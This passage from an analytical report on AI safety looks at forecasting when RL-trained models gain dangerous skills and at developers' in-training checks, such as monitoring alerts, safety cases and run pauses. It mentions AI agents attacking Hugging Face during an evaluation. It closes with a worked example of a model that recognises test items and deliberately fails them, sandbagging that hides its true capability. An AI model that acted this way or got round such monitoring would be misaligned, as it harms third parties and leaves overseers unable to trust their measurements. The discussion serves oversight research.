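| 0.9 | 5.6 | 3.3 |

The loss changes the model most when the model is bad at the steps, while the reward changes it very little until it is fairly good at them. A late rise in exact-match accuracy can be an artefact of the score, but in this kind of RL the model trains on the score, so a late start in learning can be real.

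In the method that He and colleagues used, the model gives five answers to each problem, and training favours those with an above-average reward. If all five are wrong or all five are right, the reward gives no direction for improvement. With p = 0.3, only about 1% of the groups of five contain a correct answer. With p = 0.8, about 86% contain both correct and incorrect answers. A composite trained only in this way would make little progress until its components were good enough for the model to succeed occasionally, which is close to sequential learning.

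This argument is based on the form of the reward rather than on observation. He and colleagues compared trained models but don't report which skills started to improve first. RL also starts from a pretrained model that may already have the components. In that case, the composite can improve from the start of RL, and the components may improve with it. He and colleagues explain why the components would improve too. If any mistake in the first step of a task ruins the whole task, a model that completes 90% of the tasks must get the first step right at least 90% of the time.

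Other evidence shows that RL can teach models to combine skills. He and colleagues cite work by Lifan Yuan and others in which models learned through RL to apply one text operation to the result of another. The poor transfer from components in He and colleagues' own experiments therefore suggests that practice on the parts may not be enough, not that RL can't teach models to combine them.

RL can change a model quickly. The training runs lasted just 30 steps, so a tester who waited for the usual pretraining interval between checkpoints could miss the whole change. The test problems also have to be longer than those in training. When He et al. trained models to imitate worked solutions, the models did well at the trained lengths but much worse on longer problems, where RL-trained models held up better. A test at the trained lengths would have missed most of this difference.

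Even a success rate near zero can also produce many successes when there are many attempts. With 128 problems per training step and five answers to each, 30 training steps produce 19,200 answers. If each answer were an attempt at a five-step task with a success probability of p = 0.3 at each step, about 47 would succeed. A separate 100-item test would show no successes nearly four times out of five. If the task were a harmful action, each success during training could be an incident.

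### Forecasts from the loss and from smaller runs

A tester could also try to forecast skills from the average loss. Du and colleagues found that models of three sizes had similar benchmark scores when they had the same loss, but those models were trained on the same data. Liu and colleagues cite several studies, including one by Lourie, Hu and Cho from 2025, for the view that loss doesn't directly track performance on particular tasks. In 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues instead fine-tuned models on a task (trained them further on examples of it) to predict whether the ability would appear in more capable models.

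This matters for policy because OpenAI wants to use perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, as one sign that a model has reached a safety threshold. This comes from *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, so the details may be unreliable. The summary also reports that OpenAI would combine perplexity with other tests and has published how its own scores changed over time.

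Perplexity moves smoothly and is hard to mistake for zero. But it can hide a gain in a specific skill almost completely, as the average loss hid the breakthroughs that Kangaslahti and colleagues found. Suppose a skill affects one token in a thousand, and the model's probability for those tokens rises from 10% to 90%. The average loss falls by 0.0022 nats, which takes a perplexity of 11.00 to 10.98. RL rewards solutions rather than the prediction of ordinary text, so it can probably improve a skill without lowering perplexity. To get comparable scores, developers would also have to use the same text and account for differences in how models split it into tokens.

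Developers can also use smaller training runs to forecast what a larger one will learn. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI held back its largest planned RL run while it did smaller-scale training and evaluations to study the model's behaviour and check its safeguards. Small runs can reveal problems with less compute, but they predict the large run only if it resembles them. The correlations Liu and colleagues found between models give some reason to expect skills to appear in a similar order, though only for simple tasks during pretraining.

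### What developers check before training ends

Under the rules described here, developers decide when to test a model based on the amount of computation, the stage of development or alarms during training. The rules don't rely on skills appearing in a particular order, either to decide when to test or to conclude that a model can't have a capability yet.

An early version of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, compared three developers' early policies, which typically called for evaluations during training as well as before and after deployment. The forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework* summarises the beta version of that framework, under which OpenAI would test for dangerous capabilities at least every time the effective training compute doubled, after fine-tuning the model to bring those capabilities out.

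The length of the interval matters because a skill could appear between two tests. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* argued that in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from the prompt, had fully emerged over a fivefold increase in compute, so another important change might take a threefold increase or less. Testing at every doubling of compute guarantees at least one test during a threefold increase, but testing at every fourfold increase does not. Even tests at every doubling leave long gaps late in training, since the second half of the run could have no test until the end.

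The risk assessments in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* apply to models the company has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally, where a model might get around human oversight. OpenAI (2026) published the framework in May to explain how its practices align with new legal requirements, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework describes one company's approach to compliance, so it doesn't settle what the laws require of a model still in training.

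OpenAI went further in September 2026, after its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* states that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation or nuclear power, though OpenAI calls that an aspiration. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only RL training. They therefore don't apply to pretraining, which most experiments on the order of learning study.

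*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language news article by 卜, describes OpenAI's review process. Someone other than the author of the safety case looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. A training run pauses automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI aims to raise such alerts within 30 minutes, and that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

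Alerts of this kind respond to what a model does, such as trying to gain unauthorised access. They don't depend on any theory of how skills develop, which is a strength. But they can only go off once the model has started to act, whereas testing it on the separate steps might show beforehand that it is close to being able to do the whole task.

Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that OpenAI resumed RL training of its frontier models on 1 October with additional safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to move to the next stage, and OpenAI requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. During the research stage, OpenAI is less certain that the model will behave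 well, so it relies more on isolation and monitoring than on the model's good behaviour.

Under the September guidelines, developers should also track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels at which this would block a run. Such recognition could undermine every forecast in this section. Suppose a model's true accuracy on each of five steps is 0.84, but it recognises a fifth of the test items and deliberately fails them. Its measured accuracy is then 0.67, which predicts a 14% success rate on the whole task, although the model can actually achieve 42%.
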